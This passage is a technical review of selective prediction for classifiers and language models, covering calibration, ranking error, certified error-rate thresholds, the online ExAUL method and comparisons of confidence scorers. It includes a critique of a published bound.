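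Some calibration methods do harm by creating ties. Histogram binning sorts the scores into a few intervals and gives every answer in an interval the same new score. Isotonic regression fits a rising step function, which also gives a range of scores the same new value. Rabanser and Papernot list both as methods that leave the set of accepted answers identical, but later warn against binning because it destroys the order within each interval. The warning is correct and also applies to the flat steps of isotonic regression. Suppose the top group of 30% of right and 10% of wrong answers began as two separate scores. The higher score went to 15% of the right answers and 1% of the wrong ones, and the lower to another 15% and 9%. Releasing only the answers with the higher score gives a 1.6% error rate at 12.2% coverage. Once a calibration method has merged the two scores, the system can no longer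 get its error rate below 7.7%.

Temperature scaling, another common method, divides all the logits by the same number, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. This never changes the order of the inputs when there are two possible answers, but it can when there are three or more, because the highest probability then also depends on how the remaining probability is distributed. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with logits of (−2, −3, −3) for one input and (0, −0.1, −3) for another. At a temperature of 1, the top probabilities are 0.576 and 0.512, so the system would accept the first input before the second. At a temperature of 3, they are 0.411 and 0.428, which reverses the order.

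They argue that such swaps must be very rare, because the two probabilities are equal only at isolated temperatures. But a swap does not require one of those exact temperatures. In their example, the probabilities cross at a temperature of about 1.7 and stay in reversed order at every higher temperature. How often swaps occur therefore depends on the data. In their experiments with images, temperature scaling had little effect on selective accuracy.

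Heng and Soh consider using the difference between the two largest logits as the score. This avoids the problem because temperature scaling divides every such difference by the same number, which leaves their order unchanged. They also prove that ranking by the highest probability is optimal if, for every input, that probability equals the true chance of being right. This requirement is much stronger than ordinary calibration, which scorer A in the first section met by giving every answer the same score.

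A correction that differs between groups of questions can change how the scorer ranks the questions, and so reduce how often the system declines. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) proposes a separate threshold for each class, because errors in estimated probabilities can stop Chow's rule from being optimal. It reports advantages for this approach on remote-sensing images.

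Separate thresholds for different kinds of question can help. Suppose half the questions a system receives are about history and half are about chemistry. The history answers all score 0.9, but only 70% are right, while the chemistry answers all score 0.8 and 80% are right. With a single threshold, the system releases the history answers first, at an error rate of 30%. If it answers everything, the error rate falls to 25%, so it cannot meet a target error rate of 20%. With a threshold above 0.9 for history and one below 0.8 for chemistry, it answers half the questions and meets the target exactly. To set these thresholds, the developer needs enough questions with known answers in each subject to discover that the history scores are too high.

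### The gap from the perfect-ordering limit

Rabanser and Papernot measure a system's shortfall as a gap in accuracy. At each coverage, they subtract the accuracy of the system's answers from the accuracy that perfect ordering would give with the same generator. They attribute the gap to five sources:

- Bayes noise: even the best possible rule gets some ambiguous questions wrong.
- Approximation error: the generator is worse than the best possible rule, for instance because the model is too simple.
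- Ranking error: the scorer accepts a different set of questions from the one that the true probabilities would pick, which lowers the accuracy.
- Statistical noise: the measured gap varies by chance because the test set is finite.
- Remaining slack: training stops short of the best attainable model, or the questions in use differ from those in training. An appendix adds ties and errors in setting the threshold.

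Rabanser and Papernot state that statistical noise shrinks with the square root of the number of test questions. At low coverage the noise is larger than this suggests, because measured accuracy counts only the questions the system answers. With 1,000 test questions and 5% coverage, the system answers 50.

For the true gap, without statistical noise, there is an exact identity with two parts:

gap = shortfall of the probability-ranking limit + ranking error

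The shortfall is the accuracy under perfect ordering minus the accuracy under ranking by true probabilities. The ranking error is the accuracy under ranking by true probabilities minus the system's actual accuracy. For every generator and scorer, the two add up to the accuracy under perfect ordering minus the system's actual accuracy, because the accuracy under ranking by true probabilities cancels.

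The smooth and split generators from the previous section, both with a base accuracy of 75%, illustrate the difference. Suppose a system declines 40% of questions at random. With either generator, its accuracy stays at 75%, while perfect ordering would give 100%, a gap of 25 percentage points. With the split generator, scoring by true probabilities would leave only questions the system is certain to get right, so all 25 points are ranking error and a better scorer could recover them. With the smooth generator, scoring by true probabilities would raise accuracy only to 85%. Ranking error accounts for 10 points, and no scorer can recover the other 15 without more information.

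A small gap in accuracy can go with a large difference in how often a system declines to answer. At 20% coverage, a system with the smooth generator and exact probabilities is only five percentage points less accurate than it would be with perfect ordering. Yet at a 5% error target, it declines 80% of questions, compared with 21.1% under perfect ordering.

Rabanser and Papernot suggest testing for ranking error by training a second model to predict which answers are wrong. If its predictions are better than those implied by the system's own scores, the scores are missing usable information. They add that if no second model does better, the system is close to the perfect-ordering limit, but this does not follow. With the smooth generator and exact probabilities, no second model could do better with the same information, yet the system is far from perfect ordering. Failing to find a better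 predictor is evidence only that the system is close to the probability-ranking limit, and this evidence is weak if the models tried were not capable of finding the mistakes.

### A flaw in the published bound

The paper's main theorem, that the true gap is at most the sum of Bayes noise, approximation error and ranking error, is false as printed. A counterexample is a generator that always answers "yes" to yes-or-no questions when "yes" is right 10% of the time and nothing in the input shows when. Its base accuracy is 10%. At 10% coverage, perfect ordering would give 100% accuracy, but any real scorer gives 10%, so the gap is 0.9.

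The three terms add up to only 0.1:

- Bayes noise is 0.1, because the best possible rule always answers "no" and is wrong 10% of the time.
- Approximation error is 0. The paper defines it as the average absolute difference between the chance that the generator is right and the chance that "yes" is right, and for this generator the two are the same number.
- Ranking error is 0, because every answer is equally likely to be right.

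The definition of approximation error causes the problem here. The worst possible generator in this example has an approximation error of zero, while a generator that followed the best possible rule, always answering "no", would have an approximation error of 0.8.

The proof also wrongly moves from a base accuracy of *a* to the conclusion that the generator must be certain to be right on at least a share *a* of questions. The smooth generator is a counterexample, since it is right on 75% of questions without being certain to be right on any. A later step replaces approximation error and Bayes noise with the average difference between an answer's chance of being right and whether it is right, and that average is always zero.

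The bound does hold if the generator always gives the most probable answer. Bayes noise among the accepted questions then equals the selective risk, and the gap cannot exceed the selective risk because accuracy under perfect ordering is at most 100%. Redefining approximation error as the best rule's chance of being right minus the generator's would make the bound hold for every generator, because Bayes noise and approximation error would then always add up to the selective risk. But the bound would then be trivial, and it would hold even without the ranking term.

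The theorem also appears in Rabanser's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), and there seems to be no corrected version. The five sources are still a useful list of things that can go wrong, but developers cannot add up the terms as printed and treat the total as an upper limit on the gap. The perfect-ordering limit is sound, because it follows from counting right answers. The two-part identity is also sound and follows from a line in the paper's proof. The finding that strictly order-preserving calibration leaves the gap unchanged does not depend on the theorem, and neither do the paper's measurements of the gap.

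Ranking error is at most the share of questions on which the scorer's choice and the ideal choice differ, divided by twice the coverage. The share counts both questions wrongly accepted and questions wrongly declined. The paper leaves out the division, which matters for strict targets. Suppose a scorer wrongly declines 1% of all questions and accepts an equal number of others on which the generator's chance of being right is 50 percentage points lower. This lowers the accuracy of the given answers by about 0.6 points at 80% coverage, but by 5 points at 10% coverage, which is all the error a 5% target allows.

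## Procedures that guarantee an error rate, and how much they decline

The limits in the previous sections use a system's true error rates, which developers can only estimate from a sample of questions with known answers. These estimates depend partly on luck. A system that gets 10% of its answers wrong will still get 20 in a row right about one time in eight. A certified threshold allows for this by guaranteeing, with a stated confidence such as 95%, that the true selective risk is at most α. The guarantee requires the system to decline more questions.

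### Certifying one threshold

Suppose a developer fixes a threshold in advance, runs the system on questions with known answers and grades the answers that pass. Let *m* be the number of answers that pass and *k* the number of those that are wrong. If the true selective risk is θ, then *k* has a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in *m* tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability θ. Let δ be the chance of a false guarantee that the user will tolerate, so 95% confidence means δ = 5%. The upper bound on the risk is the largest θ for which the probability of *k* or fewer errors is at least δ. If this bound is at or below α, the developer can certify the threshold.

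For example, if 10 of 400 accepted answers are wrong, the measured error rate is 2.5% and the upper bound is 4.2%, so the developer can certify a 5% target but not a 4% one.

If the true error rate among accepted answers is θ, the probability that a sample of *m* accepted answers contains no errors is (1 − θ)^*m*. When a sample has no errors, setting this probability equal to δ and solving for θ gives an upper bound on the error rate of 1 − δ^(1/*m*), with confidence 1 − δ. At 95% confidence, the developer needs 59 accepted answers without an error to certify an error rate of at most 5%, and 299 to certify at most 1%. Each error in the sample raises the number required.

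| Wrong answers in the sample | Accepted answers needed for α = 5% | Accepted answers needed for α = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 5 | 208 | 1,049 |

Only accepted answers count toward certification, so stricter thresholds require more labeled questions. If a threshold passes one answer in five, the developer has to label about 300 questions to get 59 accepted answers, and about 1,500 to get 299.

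A system that only just meets its target will usually fail the test. If its true selective risk is 4%, the chance that 59 accepted answers contain no errors is 9%. To pass reliably, the developer needs a larger sample or a stricter threshold, and a stricter threshold makes the system decline more often.

The smooth generator's probability of being right is spread evenly from 0.5 to 1. With exact probabilities as scores, a system using this generator can answer 20% of questions at a 5% target error rate. With 10,000 labelled questions, a developer could typically certify about 16% coverage, accepting 1,600 answers of which about 64 would be wrong. With 1,000 labelled questions, a threshold that accepts 60 answers (6% coverage) passes only if all 60 are right, which happens about 40% of the time.

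### Searching for the threshold

Developers usually want the loosest threshold that passes, so they have to test several, and each test is another chance for a bad threshold to pass by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv dealt with this in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), which certified thresholds for classifiers. Lee and colleagues describe the procedure as a binary search:

1. Sort the labelled examples by score and use the middle score as the first threshold.
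2. Count the accepted answers and the errors among them, and calculate the upper bound.
3. If the bound is at or below the target, try a looser threshold, halfway through the remaining range. Otherwise, try a stricter one.
4. Repeat until the range cannot be halved again.

With *n* labelled examples this takes about log₂ *n* steps, and the procedure divides δ by the number of steps. With 1,000 examples there are ten steps, so 95% overall confidence requires 99.5% confidence in each test. The number of error-free answers needed rises from 59 to 104 for a 5% target, and from 299 to 528 for a 1% target. The sample with 10 errors in 400 answers now has an upper bound of 5.3%, so it no longer meets the 5% target.

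*COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same binomial bound without dividing δ. It chooses the loosest threshold that passes along with every stricter one. If the developer tests a fixed list of thresholds from strict to loose and stops at the first failure, the system can exceed its target error rate only if the first bad threshold on the list passes by chance. The probability of that is at most δ, however long the list is.

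Taken literally, though, the rule would never select anything. The strictest thresholds accept almost no answers, and with only one accepted answer, the upper bound on the error rate is 95% even if that answer is right. The developer therefore has to start the list at a threshold likely to accept enough answers, and choose it without looking at which answers are right.

Wang and colleagues tested COIN on two sets of text questions, including TriviaQA, and one set of questions about images. They report that it kept the error rate within the target and retained more correct answers than conformal alignment, an earlier method that compares each new answer with the whole labelled sample.

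Developers can also replace the binomial bound with one that is faster to compute, such as Hoeffding's inequality, which in its simplest form adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2*m*)) to the measured error rate. At 95% confidence, certifying an error rate of at most 5% takes 600 error-free answers with Hoeffding's inequality, compared with 59 with the binomial bound. Certifying 1% takes 14,979, compared with 299. For strict targets, the extra labelling or lost coverage would far outweigh the computing time saved.

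### Certifying answers in free text

*Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models* adapted Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure to language models, which can word the same right answer in many ways. With exact-match grading, the procedure failed to certify a 25% error rate for GPT-3.5-Turbo in any of 100 random splits of the data. For example, when asked who plays Draco Malfoy, the model answered Tom Felton, which exact match counts as an error because the reference answer was Thomas Andrew Felton.

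Grading by entailment solves this problem, but people have to do the grading. Lee and colleagues labelled 4,595 answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo and 7,374 from Alpaca-7B, a small open model. Both models are long out of date. The questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries.

The guarantee covers answers that graders accept as correct, which is slightly different from requiring that the reference answer strictly follow from the generated one. In one of the paper's examples, the reference gives a film's release date as December 25, 2008, and the model says only 2008. The paper labels this answer correct, and most users would accept it, but the full date does not follow from the year.

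To save labelling, the method also uses questions whose generated answers nobody has graded. A second model compares each of these answers with the reference and marks it right or wrong. The true error rate can then be split into three parts:

true error rate = share marked wrong + share wrong but marked right − share right but marked wrong

The ungraded answers give an upper bound on the first part, and the human labels give bounds on the other two. In the experiments, the method used 10,000 ungraded answers and three quarters of the available human labels.

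Sometimes the method cannot certify any threshold at the user's target error rate. It then returns the threshold with the lowest upper bound it found, together with that bound. A user who asked for 25% might get a guarantee of 30%. The guarantee is still valid, but the user has to check the returned bound and decide whether it is acceptable.

### The effect of the generator and the scorer

Lee and colleagues set a target of 25% at 98% confidence and compared two scorers: the probability that the model assigns to its answer, and a self-consistency score, which measures how well repeated samples from the generator agree with the answer. The full method also tries both scorers together, with a threshold on each, and chooses among the three options.

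| Method | Scorer | Coverage, GPT-3.5-Turbo | Coverage, Alpaca-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All human labels | answer probability | 64.7% | 17.7% |
| All human labels | self-consistency | 86.0% | 41.5% |
| Some human labels, plus ungraded answers | answer probability | 28.3%, target not certified | 15.8%, target not certified |
| Some human labels, plus ungraded answers | self-consistency | 77.7% | 32.0% |
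| Some human labels, plus ungraded answers | automatic choice | 73.3% | 31.7% |

(The 64.7% and 41.5% follow from averages in the paper.)

With the automatic choice, the system declined 27% of questions when GPT-3.5-Turbo generated the answers and 68% when Alpaca-7B did. The procedure, target and question source were the same, so the difference comes mainly from the generators and how well the scorers work on their answers.

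The scorer also made a large difference. With all human labels, switching from answer probability to self-consistency raised coverage by 21 percentage points for GPT-3.5-Turbo and more than doubled it for Alpaca-7B. But self-consistency is not always better. A second set of questions was based on Wikipedia passages. On these, with GPT-3.5-Turbo and a 15% target, the method that also uses ungraded answers reached 86.1% coverage with answer probability and only 21.6% with self-consistency. The automatic choice of scorer reached 85.0%. On both sets of questions, its coverage was a few points below that of the best single scorer, but it avoided the worst one. This makes it a good option for a developer who does not know in advance which scorer will work.

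The automatic choice is the certifiable option whose upper bound is closest to the target. This favors coverage only indirectly, on the assumption that a system that uses up its allowance for errors probably answers more questions. That assumption holds when comparing looser and stricter thresholds on one scorer, but not necessarily when comparing different scorers.

The paper reports measured error rates of 15.9% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 6.9% for Alpaca-7B, far below the 25% target. These rates are more likely low because they are shares of all questions, including those the systems declined to answer, than because the bound is too loose, which is Lee and colleagues' explanation. Dividing the rates by coverage gives 21.7% and 21.6%. This is about what one would expect, because the search stops where one more accepted answer would push the bound over the target, and with thousands of labels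 the true selective risk at that point should be only a little below 25%. If this is right, the two systems were compared at almost the same selective risk, and the bound was much tighter than the paper suggests.

### Learning from thumbs up and thumbs down

The methods described so far need labelled questions from the same source as the questions the system will face. A chatbot in use may not have these, because its users change topics and the only feedback may be a thumbs up or thumbs down on the answers it gives. Lee, Jung and Park designed their online method, ExAUL, for this situation.

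ExAUL keeps a weight for each of 1,000 possible thresholds. For each question, it draws a threshold at random, with heavier thresholds more likely, and answers if the score reaches it. It then calculates a loss and moves weight towards thresholds with lower losses. The loss depends on what happened:

- for a right answer, 0
- for a wrong answer, λ / (1 + λ)
- for declining, (1 + αλ) / (1 + λ)

The number λ sets how heavily errors count compared with declining. Lee, Jung and Park set it to √*T*, where *T* is the number of questions, so for 30,000 questions λ is about 173.

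ExAUL learns quickly because it can use one user reaction to evaluate many thresholds. Suppose an answer scores 0.7, the drawn threshold is 0.5 and the user gives a thumbs up. The system would have released the same answer at any threshold up to 0.7, so ExAUL can calculate the loss for all of them. If the drawn threshold had been 0.8, the system would have declined, as it would at any other threshold above 0.7. With 1,000 thresholds, sharing feedback in this way lowers the guaranteed limit on extra loss during learning by a factor of about 30, compared with a standard method that updates only the threshold it used.

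The loss makes the system decline more than its target requires. The loss for declining is α + 1/λ times the loss for an error, so by Chow's rule, expected loss is lowest when the system releases only answers whose chance of being wrong is below this ratio. At a 5% target and 30,000 questions, the ratio is 5.6%. But the target limits the average error rate among released answers, so the system could release some riskier answers and still meet it. With the smooth generator and exact probabilities, the system declines 89% of questions at the threshold with the lowest loss and has a selective risk of 2.8%, although declining 80% would be enough to meet the 5% target.

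The experiments fit this explanation. Lee, Jung and Park also tested a version that learns whether every answer is right, including those it withholds. In a test on single claims from longer answers, with a 30% target, this version withheld 74% of claims despite having better information, compared with 68% for ExAUL. Learning the loss more accurately took its selective risk further below the target, to 21.1%, compared with 25.4% for ExAUL.

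### From regret to selective risk

ExAUL's guarantee starts from regret, a standard measure in online learning that equals the system's total loss minus the total loss of the best single threshold in hindsight. Lee, Jung and Park prove that, with high probability, regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of questions. This limit holds even if an adversary picks each question after seeing all the system's earlier choices.

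To convert regret into an error rate, they define the violation, *V*, as the number of wrong answers minus α times the number of answers given. If *V* is zero or negative, the system has met its target. A system that always declines has a violation of zero, so the threshold with the smallest violation has a *V* of at most zero. A system with low regret cannot do much worse than this threshold, which gives

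*V* ≤ (number of answers + (1 + λ) × regret) / λ

Dividing *V* by the number of answers gives the amount by which selective risk exceeds α. The number of answers is *T* × (1 − inefficiency), so the regret term in the result contains the factor 1 / (1 − inefficiency), and the guarantee weakens as the system declines more often.

The table gives the largest excess over the target that the theorem allows with 95% confidence and 1,000 possible thresholds.

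| Coverage | After 30,000 questions | After 3 million questions |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.5 percentage points | 0.7 |
| 50% | 14.4 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 69.9 | 6.9 |

A system with a 5% target that has answered half of 30,000 questions could have a selective risk of 19.4% without contradicting the theorem. In this range the guarantee is too weak to be much use in practice, and the evidence that ExAUL controls errors comes from experiments.

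### Results with GPT-5.4

Lee, Jung and Park tested ExAUL with GPT-5.4 and with Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller open model. A third model, GPT-5.4-nano, played the user and judged the answers. It agreed with human labels on about 92% of a sample of 4,300 answers. The scorer was self-consistency over five samples. On Natural Questions, with a 20% target and 30,000 questions, the selective risks were:

| Method | GPT-5.4 | Llama 3.1 8B |
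|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 28.2% | 44.8% |
| Standard method, updating one threshold at a time | 24.6% | 34.4% |
| ExAUL | 18.1% | 19.9% |
| Version with full feedback | 16.6% | 17.2% |

ExAUL met the target with both generators, while the standard method missed it with both. At these base accuracies, even a system with perfect ordering would have to decline 10% of questions for GPT-5.4 and 31% for Llama.

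On TriviaQA, with a 5% target, ExAUL again came closer to the target than the standard method. When the questions switched from general knowledge to medical exams (MedQA), ExAUL kept selective risk close to the target by declining more often. In a simulated conversation about Wikipedia passages, with a 10% target, its selective risk fell to about 11% after 15,000 questions, compared with about 19% for a system that answered everything.

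Wrong feedback had a limited effect on selective risk. When Lee, Jung and Park flipped 10% of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on Natural Questions, selective risk stayed within one percentage point of the 20% target. With 20% flipped, it exceeded the target by up to 2.9 points. Real users' feedback may be less useful than these randomly flipped ratings, because their mistakes are not random. Users often do not know the answer to the question they asked, and may give a thumbs up to a convincing error.

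They also replaced half of the scores with random numbers. ExAUL still kept selective risk near 20%, but coverage fell. The theorem holds for any scorer, even a useless one, because a system can always respond to bad scores by declining to answer.

### Nearly half the answers tie at the top

With GPT-5.4 on Natural Questions, the self-consistency scorer gives 44.5% of answers its highest possible score, and 14.8% of those answers are wrong. GPT-5.4 often repeats the same mistake in all five samples, and the mistake then gets the same score as a right answer repeated five times.

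A threshold releases either all of these tied answers or none. If answers with lower scores are no more accurate, 14.8% is the floor on selective risk described in the previous section. At a target of 15%, a system with this scorer can release the tied answers and decline about 55% of questions, but at a target of 14% it has to decline every question.

The generator is not the limiting factor here, because GPT-5.4 answers 71.8% of these questions correctly. If the scorer ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, the system could meet a 10% error target by declining only 20% of the questions.

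For targets below 14.8%, ExAUL moves towards always declining, as it should. But it releases some answers while it is still learning, and its measured selective risk is above the target. For example, if it releases 40 of 30,000 answers and 6 are wrong, its selective risk is 15%, three times a 5% target. The system still satisfies the theorem, because a 5% target allows 2 errors in 40 answers, and the violation of 4 errors is tiny compared with 30,000 questions.

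Lee, Jung and Park attribute this case to a poorly calibrated score, but after recalibration the tied answers would still share the same score. To meet a stricter target, the system needs a scorer that separates the wrong answers in this group from the right ones.

The paper rightly states that "with a poorly calibrated score or a weak generator, ExAUL may abstain more often". In the extreme case of the tied scores, it abstains on every question.

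### Coverage and subgroups

These guarantees set no minimum coverage, so a system "certified at 5%" can answer 80% of questions or none. Coverage is easy to measure without labels. A developer only has to run the system on a large number of typical questions and count how many scores reach the threshold.

The methods that use a labelled sample also assume that future questions come from the same source as the sample. Suppose a system gets 6% of its answers to easy questions wrong and 18% of its answers to hard ones. If 80% of its answers are to easy questions, its selective risk is 8.4%, which meets a 10% target. If 80% are to hard questions, the risk rises to 15.6%, even with the same generator, scorer and threshold.

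ExAUL's guarantee allows the mix to change, but it still applies only to the average over all answers. Lee, Jung and Park mixed Natural Questions with the easier TriviaQA in different proportions, with a 10% target and 60,000 questions. For GPT-5.4 in a steady mix, the results were:

| Share of Natural Questions | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective risk | 7.0% | 8.7% | 10.5% | 13.8% |

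Across the mixes and both generators, 16% to 21% of the answers to Natural Questions were wrong, compared with 5% to 7% for TriviaQA. With 40% Natural Questions, the system met its 10% target overall because the low error rate on TriviaQA offset the rate on Natural Questions, which was around twice the target. Even the 13.8% error rate does not violate the theorem, which at this length allows an excess of at least 5.3 percentage points.

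A developer could certify each subgroup separately, but would need a separate sample for each. With 20 topics and a 5% error target, each topic needs 117 accepted answers without an error to give 95% confidence that all 20 guarantees hold at once. That is 2,340 answers in total, compared with 59 for a single guarantee on the average error rate. Topics where the generator is weak would also need stricter thresholds, so the system would decline most often on the questions where it is most likely to mislead users.

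## Experiments that change the scorer

A developer who can't change the generator can still try different scorers. If the candidate answers stay the same, so do the base accuracy and the perfect-ordering limit, and any change in how often the system declines at a given error rate must come from the ranking. Most of the experiments below keep the answers fixed. A few also change them, which makes the results harder to interpret.

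### What each scorer reads

Suppose the question is who wrote *Middlemarch*, and the generator answers "George Eliot".

The likelihood of the answer is the score that takes the least computation. A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that it writes, and the scorer averages the logarithms of these probabilities. This needs no extra run of the model, but it measures confidence in a particular wording. If the generator splits its probability between "George Eliot" and "Mary Ann Evans", the novelist's real name, either answer scores too low.

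Self-consistency scores avoid this problem by comparing the meanings of repeated samples. Semantic entropy, a popular version, groups samples that have the same meaning and calculates −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of samples in each group. Low entropy counts as high confidence. If seven of ten samples name Eliot, two name Jane Austen and one names Charlotte Brontë, the entropy is 0.80. If all ten name the same person, it is 0, even if they all name the wrong one.

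A developer can also prompt the model to state its confidence as a number. Terven and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, note that these numbers are often too high. Overconfidence alone would not harm the ranking, but if the model writes "95%" after most of its answers, those answers are tied. The true-or-false score described in the first section is less prone to ties because it uses the model's logits instead of a number the model writes.

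A probe is a small classifier that uses the generator's internal activity, the numbers the network computes at each token, to predict whether the generator will answer a question correctly. It adds almost no computing time and can run before the generator has written a word, but the developer needs questions with known answers to train it.

A verifier is a separate model, or a separately trained copy of the generator, that takes the question and the finished answer as input and estimates whether the answer is right.

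### Seven scorers on the same answers

*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) compared seven scorers on answers from four small language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical research) and MedicalQA (medical exam questions without the answer options). The scorers were likelihood, semantic entropy, a probe trained to predict correctness, a lower-compute probe trained to predict semantic entropy, and three combinations.

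Their main measure is the excess area, the area between a scorer's risk-coverage curve and the curve for perfect ordering. It is hard to interpret alone, but it can be compared with the excess area for declining at random. The area under the flat curve of random declining is 1 − *a*, and the area under the perfect-ordering curve is 1 − *a* + *a* ln *a*, so the excess area for random declining is −*a* ln *a*. Dividing a scorer's excess area by this number and subtracting the result from 1 gives the share of the gap between random and perfect ordering that the scorer closes.

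| Scorer | TriviaQA | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 30% | 32% | 21% |
| Semantic entropy | 69% | 54% | 37% |
| Probe for semantic entropy | 59% | 48% | 17% |
| Probe for correctness | 65% | 48% | 29% |
| Correctness probe plus semantic entropy | 74% | 55% | 33% |

(Each figure is an average over the four models.)

On trivia, replacing likelihood with semantic entropy more than doubles the share. Adding the probe raises it a little further on average, but each model has only about 150 test questions, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. All the scorers do worst on MedicalQA, where the generators' base accuracies are only 17% to 23%.

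The results vary more between generators than the averages show. On TriviaQA, likelihood covers 62% of the distance for Ministral 8B and 1% for Gemma 3 4B, which is no better than declining at random. Semantic entropy covers more of the distance than the correctness probe for Llama 3.2 3B (84% against 69%) but less for Qwen3 4B (72% against 81%). Many of Qwen's answers, right and wrong, have a semantic entropy of exactly zero, the same kind of tie that GPT-5.4 produced in the previous section. The probe gives these tied answers different scores and often rates the wrong ones as riskier.

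Phillips and colleagues also looked at strict targets, where the averages are less informative. For Ministral on BioASQ, semantic entropy has the highest ROC AUC of the seven scorers, 0.81. Yet it cannot reach a 15% error rate without declining nearly every question, although perfect ordering would allow 59% coverage at that rate. Adding the correctness probe makes lower error rates reachable, even though the combined score has a slightly lower ROC AUC of 0.79.

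With six of the seven scorers, the system using Gemma apparently answered no MedicalQA questions at any target from 5% to 30%. All six have the calibration error that Phillips and colleagues assign to a system that always declines. Gemma's base accuracy is 17.3%, so perfect ordering would allow 18% coverage at the 5% target and 25% at the 30% target.

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) reports a seemingly contrary result. On ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, a system using Qwen3-4B and a likelihood score answered 85% of questions, and 7% of its answers were wrong. With a probe trained to predict correctness instead of the likelihood score, it answered only 5%. Likelihood probably does well here because the system chooses from a few listed options, so different wordings of the same answer aren't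 a problem. The paper attributes the probe's failure to poor calibration. But a threshold set from data can compensate for any miscalibration that preserves the order of the scores, so poor ranking or ties among the highest-scored answers seem a more likely cause.

### Recalibration and ensembles on photographs

Rabanser and Papernot tested the claim that recalibration does little for selective answering. They trained three image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, and compared four methods:

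- the softmax score, which is the classifier's highest category probability
- the softmax score after temperature scaling
- self-adaptive training, which relabels uncertain photographs during training and adds an "abstain" category
- an ensemble of five separately trained networks, which averages their predictions

The table gives the excess area, followed in brackets by the calibration error, the average difference between the score and the actual accuracy.

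| Method | Small network | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.086 (0.142) | 0.033 (0.052) | 0.031 (0.066) |
| Temperature scaling | 0.085 (0.008) | 0.033 (0.045) | 0.032 (0.050) |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 (0.116) | 0.028 (0.034) | 0.028 (0.046) |
| Ensemble | 0.065 (0.019) | 0.026 (0.026) | 0.026 (0.030) |

For the small network, temperature scaling removed 94% of the calibration error but only 1% of the excess area. The ensembles reduced the excess area by 16% to 24%. In a small test with the language model Gemma 3 4B, temperature scaling also improved calibration without narrowing the gap, while an ensemble of five fine-tuned copies narrowed it.

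However, ensembles and self-adaptive training also change the answers. A more accurate generator usually has a smaller excess area even if its scorer is no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, so part of the ensembles' gain may come from more accurate answers.

An experiment in Rabanser's thesis removes this difficulty by matching the base accuracy of every method at 75.1%. It also includes a scorer that does not change the network's answers. The scorer uses checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. It counts the checkpoints that disagree with the final network about a photograph, giving more weight to later ones. A photograph gets low confidence if the network kept changing its answer until the end of training.

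Rabanser reports accuracy at coverages of 10%, 20% and so on. Drawing straight lines between these points gives the coverage at a fixed error rate:

| Method | α = 10% | α = 5% | α = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 60% | 40% | below 10% |
| Self-adaptive training | 61% | 41% | below 10% |
| Checkpoint disagreement | 61% | 48% | 17% |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 61% | 49% | 20% |
| Ensemble plus checkpoint disagreement | 62% | 50% | 23% |
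| Perfect ordering | 83% | 79% | 76% |

At a 5% target, the share of photographs the softmax system answers is 39 percentage points lower than perfect ordering would allow, and the ensemble recovers about 9 of those points. At a 1% target, the softmax system answers almost no photographs, while the better scorers allow a system to answer a fifth of them.

The gains at 10% are probably larger than the table shows. The reported accuracies at 60% coverage imply that the ensemble is right on 79% of the photographs ranked between 60% and 70% from the top, but on only 67% of those ranked just above them. The same odd dip appears for the other two methods that use checkpoints or ensembles. Linear interpolation between the neighboring points would put the ensemble at about 65% coverage.

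Checkpoint disagreement does nearly as well as the ensemble and needs only one training run, although the system must run each photograph through 10 to 50 checkpoints. This method does not change the final network's answers, so its 8-point gain over softmax at the 5% target comes entirely from ranking them better.

Some of the remaining 30 points at the 5% target cannot be recovered because some photographs are ambiguous. To see how much usable information the scores missed, Rabanser and Papernot trained a second network to predict the classifier's mistakes. On CIFAR-100, this network gained a growing advantage over softmax scores during training, but hardly any over self-adaptive training or the ensemble. On StanfordCars, a set of car photographs, it gained little over the ensemble but more over the other methods. This suggests that the ensemble is close to the probability-ranking limit,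 but the evidence is limited because they plot how much the network's advantage changed after the first round of training, not how large it was.

### A separate selector or a model trained to decline

In an October 2026 study, Terven and colleagues compared training a separate scorer with training the generator to say "I don't know". The generator in both cases is Qwen3-14B. The baseline scorer is the corrected true-or-false score from the first section. The new scorer, which they call a selector, is a copy of Qwen3-14B with a small set of added weights. They trained it on 8,000 answers to 2,000 TriviaQA questions to predict whether an answer is right, given only the question and the answer.

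A user requests a minimum chance of being right, 65% or 85%, and the system releases an answer if its calibrated score is higher. At 65%, the baseline scorer releases 40.2% of TriviaQA answers and the selector releases 40.9%. Of those answers, 23.0% are wrong with the baseline and 16.2% with the selector, so the selector makes about 30% fewer errors at nearly the same coverage. At 85%, the baseline releases answers to two of 2,000 questions. The selector releases answers to 20.9% of questions, and 11.3% of those answers are wrong.

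Before calibration, the baseline released correct answers to 45.7% of the questions, so the generator's base accuracy is at least that high. At the selector's two error rates, perfect ordering would therefore allow coverage of at least 54% and 51%, but the selector reached only 41% and 21%.

Terven and colleagues also gave the same 8,000 labels to a method that could only rescale the baseline score. Its error rate was the same as the baseline's, and its coverage was practically the same. The labels helped only when the scorer could use them to learn something new about the questions and answers, as the theory of recalibration predicts.

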